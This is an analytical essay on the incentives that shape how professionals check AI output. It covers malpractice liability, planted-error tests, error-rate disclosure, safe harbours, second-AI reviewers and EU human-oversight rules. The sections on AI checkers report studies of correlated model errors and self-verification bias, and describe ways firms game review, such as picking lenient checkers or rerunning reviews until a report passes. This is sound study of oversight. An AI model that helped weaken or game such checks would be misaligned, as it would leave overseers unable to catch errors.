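The radiology figures allow a rough calculation of how much a fear of verdicts could distort a professional's decisions. Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree, exactly one of them is right, and either mistake would do the patient the same harm. If the doctor overrides the AI and is wrong, a juror sides with the patient 72.9% of the time. If the doctor follows the AI and it is wrong, a juror does so 50.0% of the time. The risk is the same either way when the doctor's chance of being right is

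72.9 / (72.9 + 50.0) = 59%

A doctor who is 55% sure the AI is wrong should override it for the patient's sake. But overriding carries a 33% chance of harming the patient and losing a juror's vote (0.45 × 72.9%), compared with 28% for following the AI (0.55 × 50.0%). A doctor who is between 50% and 59% sure therefore has a legal interest in following an AI they think is probably wrong. In the cancer case, that range is only 50% to 55%. The 50.0% figure comes from a case of a missed bleed, and jurors might treat other mistakes differently.

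Telling jurors the error rates makes them more lenient but barely changes this incentive. The figures for the bleed fall to 48.8% and 34.0%, but the doctor still has to be 59% sure, or 56% sure for cancer. A second reading might do more. If it cut the penalty for overriding to 52.9% and left it unchanged for doctors who agreed with the AI, the threshold would be about 51%.

The distortion is larger when one mistake is much easier to sue over than the other. Suppose an AI flags a scan, but after looking carefully the radiologist thinks the chance of a bleed is only one in 1,000. Missing a bleed would cost the patient $1 million, so overriding the AI costs the patient $1,000 on average, less than the $3,000 that more tests would cost. But the radiologist doesn't pay for the tests, and would pay if there were a bleed and the patient sued and won, so the radiologist has a reason to order them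 anyway. Baird, quoted in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, says the patient then bears the anxiety and discomfort of follow-up tests, and everyone pays through higher healthcare costs.

Some evidence suggests that professionals respond in this way. Gomaa, Hunton and Rose (2008), in *The effects of control risk and litigation risk on decision aid reliance*, found that 118 audit practitioners relied more on a decision aid when the risk of a lawsuit was high. When the client's financial controls were also weak, they relied on it still more, even as they lost confidence in their own judgements. According to an earlier summary of the experiment, *Auditors & Decision Aids*, the aid's recommendation was deliberately unrealistic, and the auditors who relied on it heavily thought doing so would help them defend themselves in court.

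*Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a set of interviews about psychiatry, reports that doctors were also wary of the legal risk when their own assessment differed from the AI's. Some may prefer not to consult AI at all. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023), a model by the business analytics expert Tinglong Dai and his colleagues, which accounts for malpractice suits, predicts that doctors will consult AI least when they are least sure what to do.

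Copying the AI's answer does no harm when the AI's judgment is better than the professional's, as it may often be. It does harm when the professional has information the AI lacks, for example when a valuer has smelled damp in the cellar. A professional who plans to accept the AI's answer whatever they find also gains nothing by checking it. A valuer who replaces the AI's false figure of $520,000 with the land registry's $400,000 has much less to fear from overriding the AI, because the registry entry proves the correction was right.

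### From mock jurors to real verdicts

Participants in these experiments read a short story and answered on their own, whereas real jurors hear witnesses, get instructions from a judge and argue with one another. Tobia and colleagues point out that each side would normally call an expert, one in favour of taking the AI's advice and one against, and nobody knows which one jurors would tend to believe.

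Deliberation could make the effect larger. Suppose a court picks 12 jurors at random from people like those in the brain bleed experiment. At least seven would initially side against the radiologist in about 92% of juries if the AI had found the bleed, but in only 39% if the AI had missed it. If the initial majority usually wins, the gap of 23 percentage points between individuals would grow to roughly 53 between juries. But a persuasive minority or a good expert witness could shrink the gap.

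Many of the professionals in the earlier examples would never face a jury. In England a judge decides negligence claims against valuers and doctors. The recent AI experiments did not test judges, but Jennings, Kneer and Reckers (1993), in *The Significance of Audit Decision Aids and Precase Jurists' Attitudes*, found that 82 American judges relied on an audit firm's guidance when they assessed claims against the firm. A firm that tells staff to follow its AI tool may therefore give claimants a standard to use against staff who don't follow it.

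Most claims also end before trial. Carey reports an estimate by Ben Strong, chief medical officer of the radiology company vRad, that the average radiologist faces one malpractice claim about every seven years, or every 100,000 scans. The expected liability from overriding the AI on any one scan is therefore small. But lawyers settle claims according to what they think a jury would do, and Tacconelli and colleagues note that liability can also affect doctors through hospital policies and insurers. If a hospital's lawyers told radiologists to order more tests whenever the AI flagged a scan, the risk of a jury verdict would influence even radiologists who never thought about juries.

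## Arrangements that could keep professionals checking

Courts deal only with errors that cause a loss and lead to a claim, but firms, lenders and regulators can act earlier. Random re-checks and central payment made Gujarat's auditors more honest, and targeted bonuses got people to use their own judgement where an AI was unsure. Insurers can inspect files. Other arrangements each change a different term of the checking condition. They matter most when AI tools are good but not perfect, since the valuer in the £100 example stops looking up sales once the tool's error rate falls to about 1.43%.

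### Planted errors

People searching for something rare tend to miss it when it appears. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a simulated baggage-screening task in which people missed targets four times as often when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did. Trained radiologists and security officers show the same effect. The calculation for the £100 check uses an assumed 70% catch rate for a valuer who looks, whatever the error rate. That may be too high for a good tool, which makes few errors.

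People's tendency to miss rare targets is hard to correct. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, researchers tried seven remedies, such as pairing two searchers or making people respond more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also caused more false alarms.

A firm can apply that remedy in ordinary work by planting errors. It puts a known mistake into some AI drafts, records whether the reviewer finds it, and removes it before the draft goes out. Airports have done something similar for years. Their X-ray systems insert stored images of guns, knives and bombs into the scans of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags, and screeners who raise an alarm then learn whether the object was inserted.

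Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million projected threat images that 728 screeners at one European airport saw over four years. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. Screeners found projected items more often than smuggled ones, so a screener who finds 90% of projected items will probably miss more than one real threat in ten.

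Scoring one person reliably also takes a lot of data. At first, about 93 images per screener were enough for 70% of the variation in scores to reflect real differences between people. By the last half-year, when most screeners were scoring highly, it took 189. A valuer who writes 200 reports a year, with a planted price in one report out of 50, would see four planted prices a year. Scores like these can be used to compare large firms or teams, but they are a poor measure of one valuer.

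Firms can also use planted errors to estimate how many real errors get through. If a firm's staff catch 70 of 100 planted wrong prices and find ten real ones in the same year, there were probably about 14 real ones, and about four reached lenders. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

It is less certain that planting errors makes people better at the job. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for rare letters among similar ones, and added trials that always contained a target. In one of their four experiments, detection of the rare letters rose from 68.7% to 74.4%. But when every planted target was the same letter, the students got no better at finding the other target letter, and eye tracking suggested that they looked first at shapes like the planted one. Similarly, a valuer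 who sees only planted errors in which the price is too high might get no better at noticing a sale of the wrong house.

Chen and Howe hoped that planted cases would let one person read each breast scan instead of two. In their small laboratory studies, people found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they got better at telling tumours from harmless spots. A false alarm in breast screening means more tests for a healthy patient, while for a valuer it means looking up a sale that turns out to be correct. Planted errors therefore suit work in which doubts are easy to settle.

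Now suppose the valuer's tool errs in 0.5% of valuations, and the lender has a wrong price planted in one valuation in 50. Checking a valuation costs the valuer £100 and saves it an average of £35 on real errors. The check also catches 70% of planted prices, so it becomes worthwhile if the valuer pays a penalty of at least about £4,600 for each one it misses. Without planted prices, the check would be worthwhile only if each uncaught real error cost the valuer at least about £28,600. When the valuer checks, the lender's expected loss per valuation falls from £250 to £75. A valuer that always checks still misses three in ten planted prices and pays an average of about £28 per valuation in penalties, which it would probably add to its fee.

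The necessary penalty doesn't rise without limit as the tool improves, which is why Yin and colleagues recommended planting errors. At an error rate of 0.29%, below which checking isn't worth its cost to anyone, the penalty would be about £5,700.

The easiest way to game tests that use planted errors is to make the errors obvious, and a firm that grades its own staff has a reason to do so. Baggage screeners sometimes recognise projected images because they look artificial, and Buser and colleagues cite a study in which a third of the images looked unrealistic. Valuers might notice that planted prices are always round numbers, or run the query through another copy of the tool and compare the answers. Screeners who meet threats only as projections may also assume that a bag is safe once the machine shows that nothing was projected. A valuer who queries a price and learns that nobody planted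 it might likewise assume it is correct without looking it up.

### Records that the injured party can see

A record of what a professional checked lets a person who lost money find out whether anyone looked, which changes their chance of getting the money back. The record helps little if the professional keeps the only copy.

*Compliance Gatekeepers* (Eckstein and Shapira, 2024) shows how this can protect an entire profession. Companies hire law firms, accountants and consultants to design systems for preventing wrongdoing and to investigate it afterwards. When a company breaks the law on a large scale, its directors may face lawsuits and public disgrace, but these advisers almost always escape. American law generally requires anyone who sues them to show bad faith at the outset, and only internal documents can show what the advisers knew. The managers who have those documents don't want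 to sue, partly because the advisers could reveal the managers' own conduct. Shareholders would gain from suing but can't get the documents.

Few claims against these advisers succeed, and market pressure doesn't keep them careful either, because the managers who choose an adviser may prefer one who looks strict to outsiders but is easy to work with in private. Eckstein and Shapira want courts to interpret shareholders' right to inspect company records as covering the advisers' work. To avoid driving advisers out of the business, they would also cap damages and reduce awards where the company was partly at fault. Their argument rests on legal doctrine and examples, so it explains why claims rarely succeed but can't show how much more careful these changes would make advisers.

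A lender has an easier legal task than those shareholders, because it can sue a valuer for carelessness without showing bad faith. But it also has trouble getting information, because a default doesn't show whether the valuation was wrong, and a lawsuit is an expensive way to find out. If the contract let the lender see the valuer's file after any default, the lender could find out cheaply, and its better chance of recovering losses would give the valuer more reason to check.

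Professionals who expect outsiders to read their files may write better notes without doing better work, or write fewer notes. The SEC could reconstruct what happened at Moody's because a committee member had put his worries about the bug in writing, and a firm that knows this may tell its staff to discuss such worries by phone. The best records are therefore ones the professional doesn't write. If the land registry kept a log of every search, with the time and the account that made it, the lender could check the valuer's story against it.

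### Disclosing AI use and error rates

Telling clients an AI tool's error rate is more useful than telling them only that a report involved AI, which does little by itself. A lender that knows the tool errs in 1.4% of valuations can see that a £100 check is worth paying for, and that it wouldn't be at 0.2%. The professional also needs the error rate, because it is the first term in the checking condition.

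A reviewer who is told too low an error rate may check too little. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked financial drafts by looking up lines in company accounts. Some of the drafts contained one wrong number. In one comparison, 30% of the drafts were wrong but the reviewer was told 3%, and it made about seven fewer lookups per draft as a result. Nine lookups were enough to catch every planted mistake, while a single lookup caught only a third. People may not adjust their checking as neatly.

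The valuer could make the same mistake. Suppose it has a 50% chance of paying for an error, and the toolmaker advertises an error rate of 0.5% when the true rate is 1.4%. The valuer skips the check because it seems to save only £88, when it would save £245. A toolmaker could arrive at such a figure honestly by testing the tool on city flats, which have many recent sales, and then selling it to valuers of farmhouses. An error rate is useful only with a description of the cases tested and the date of the test, because updates to the tool can change the rate.

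Some firms now sell opinions on whether a company's AI complies with the law, a form of disclosure through a third party. Katja Langenbucher, a law professor at Goethe University, calls them AI gatekeepers. They include established auditors and law firms, new specialist companies, and bodies appointed by law for the purpose. In *AI Gatekeepers* (2026), she argues against making them strictly liable when a certificate proves wrong.

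The standards for certifying AI systems are unsettled. Researchers don't agree on what makes a system "fair" or "explainable", and AI laws are vague and still changing, whereas accountants have much firmer rules to apply. The risk of losing their reputation usually disciplines gatekeepers, but new specialist firms have little reputation to lose and a reason to please clients with generous certificates. The public may also think that a certificate covers far more than the narrow question the firm examined. Langenbucher expects that strictly liable firms would protect themselves with excessive monitoring.

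She proposes two layers of disclosure. Firms would publish their testing methods and standards in aggregate, and give each client a short certificate or score. This would let developers see what certifiers expect while keeping each client's details confidential. She would add accreditation and independence rules like those for the EU's notified bodies, which assess whether products meet safety law. She would also add a committee inside the client, similar to an audit committee.

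Her objection to strict liability is persuasive for a certificate of fairness, but much weaker for a valuer who reports a false sale price, because the registry records the actual price. Her plan for short scores also has a weakness familiar from the rating agencies. A client who pays for the score and chooses who gives it can shop for a high one, so the independence rules matter more than the format of the certificate.

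### Protection for firms that can show a defined check

A legislature or professional body could promise that a valuer who looked up every sale in the registry won't be liable for a wrong price. Lawyers call this a *safe harbour*. It gives valuers more reason to check, because checking becomes a certain defence instead of an uncertain one.

A guaranteed defence adds only a little to a valuer's incentive to make the £100 check. Under ordinary negligence law, a valuer who took reasonable care already owes nothing, but it can't be sure that a judge will accept its check as reasonable. If it puts the odds at 50%, it keeps checking until the tool's error rate falls to about 1.2%. With a guaranteed defence, it keeps checking until the rate falls to 1%, but the lender can no longer recover anything for errors that remain in a checked report.

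A safe harbour may be more useful if firms have to give something in return for the protection, such as accepting tests with planted errors or opening their files after a default.

The main risk of protecting firms that do a defined check is that they will do nothing else. A registry search finds an invented price, but it may not reveal that a father sold the house cheaply to his daughter. A rule that protected valuers from all claims about comparable sales would remove their reason to ask whether the buyer and seller were related. Protection should therefore cover only the errors that the check can find, and someone has to revise the list of required checks as AI tools start to fail in new ways.

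Eckstein and Shapira describe how such protection goes wrong. American prosecutors often give a company credit for appointing an outside monitor, and courts give credit to directors who relied on outside professionals. Managers can then use shareholders' money to pay advisers and gain "plausible deniability". The managers point to the advisers, and the advisers say they relied on what the managers told them. Eckstein and Shapira would give credit only when the adviser faces a real threat of liability, or at least has to be open about its work.

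### A second AI as checker

A second AI can review a draft for very little money, which cuts the cost of checking more than any other arrangement, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and others (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that AI judges tend to favour models similar to themselves.

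Two newer studies also found that AI models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a legal question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that a panel of nine AI judges was equivalent to about two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

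Other tests are more encouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared three leading models as checkers of other AIs' work and found that only 16% to 21% of their errors overlapped. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which planted 100 errors in research papers, also found that different models caught different ones. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of them, while one review by that model and one by another found 56.7%. The second model may have helped because it was a better reviewer rather than a different one, since the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model. Song also couldn't verify the records of the same-model reviews.

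The type of task may explain part of the disagreement. A multiple-choice question has a few wrong answers, one of which is often tempting, while a long document gives reviewers many places to look.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why choosing a different kind of model helps less than people expect. The share of false claims that two models both accept is

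*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares that each accepts and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, which is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated. Suppose each model accepts 10% of false claims. With unrelated mistakes, both would accept 1%. With a correlation of 0.36 they accept 4.2%, and cutting the correlation to 0.26 only brings this down to 3.3%.

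Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations by averaging over pairs of models from the same family and pairs from different families. They used 15 open models and read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% for same-family pairs to 8.9% for different-family pairs, and it rose slightly when they read the verdicts a second way. A more accurate second model helped more than an unrelated one.

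Having a model check its own answers is still a bad idea. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images, and every one was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers.

The second AI also affects whether the valuer checks. Suppose the first tool is wrong in 2.5% of valuations, a second AI reviews each report for £2, and the valuer's £100 check catches 70% of the remaining errors. The lender still has a 20% chance of recovering a £50,000 loss.

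| Share of errors the second AI catches | Error rate left for the valuer | What the valuer would save by checking | Does the valuer check? | Lender's expected loss before compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second AI | 2.5% | £175 | Yes | £375 |
| 50% | 1.25% | £88 | No | £625 |
| 80% | 0.5% | £35 | No | £250 |
| 95% | 0.125% | £9 | No | £63 |

A second AI that catches half the errors, close to the share Song's mixed pair caught, makes the lender worse off because the valuer stops checking. The valuer gains £48 per valuation and the lender loses £200 after compensation. The lender gains only if the second AI catches more errors than the valuer did.

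The best way to raise that share is probably to give the second AI a source that the first one didn't use. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of AI tools for checking citations, found 30 invented references that two of the models both missed, and suggests looking such references up in a database. Even if the second AI tended to make the same mistakes as the first, it would catch nearly all invented prices by searching the land registry for every sale, but it couldn't check a judgement about damp this way.

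A firm could game this arrangement by choosing a lenient checker, as bond issuers shop for ratings. The study of three leading models found that some were stricter than others. The firm could also rerun the review until the report passes.

Reliance on a second AI may also erode the skill that a firm needs when that AI fails. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that pays for all the harm from missed errors and decides how much to spend on keeping its staff in practice. With a mediocre automated checker, staff and checker together catch 86.8% of errors, and staff alone catch 75.0% when the checker first breaks down. With an excellent checker, they catch 99.3% together, but staff alone catch only 21.5% because the organisation has stopped paying for practice. Skills decline further if the organisation pays for only 30% of the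 harm. The numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that when people harmed by errors are unlikely to recover their losses, professionals become less able to check as well as less willing.

### The EU's duty of human oversight

The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, overrule it and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

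Bauer lists employment decisions, creditworthiness, the administration of justice and education among the high-risk uses. A lender's software for judging whether a borrower can repay is probably on the list, but a tool that finds sale prices for a valuer probably isn't. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for these uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the duties now start on 2 August 2028.

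The oversight duty is meant to raise the share of errors caught, because it concerns whether the overseer could find and overrule a mistake. Under draft European Commission guidelines, adding a person who can't overturn a system's output doesn't take the system out of the high-risk class. A regulator can see that a firm named an overseer and ran a training course, but can't easily see whether the overseer could overturn the output. A firm that wants to comply cheaply will therefore only name an overseer and run the course. Bauer cites a 2023 experiment in which 40 clinicians read knee scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help.

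The Act also doesn't specify how overseers should stay competent once AI does the routine work. Gan and Gan point to a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel that can become cancer. After clinics introduced AI assistance, doctors working without it found such growths in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so a change in patients or in effort could explain part of the fall.

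The rules are stricter for reactor operators in the United States, who must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to keep their active status, and must do 40 supervised hours if they fall short. Gan and Gan suggest similar rules for people who check AI, with a minimum amount of unaided checking, regular tests without the AI, and supervision for anyone who falls behind. A test could use 100 cases with known errors, some of them planted, and 100 clean ones, so that nobody could pass by rejecting everything.

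Someone has to measure how often professionals follow a recommended practice. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, a government audit found that the regulator was not in a good position to determine how often pilots did so.
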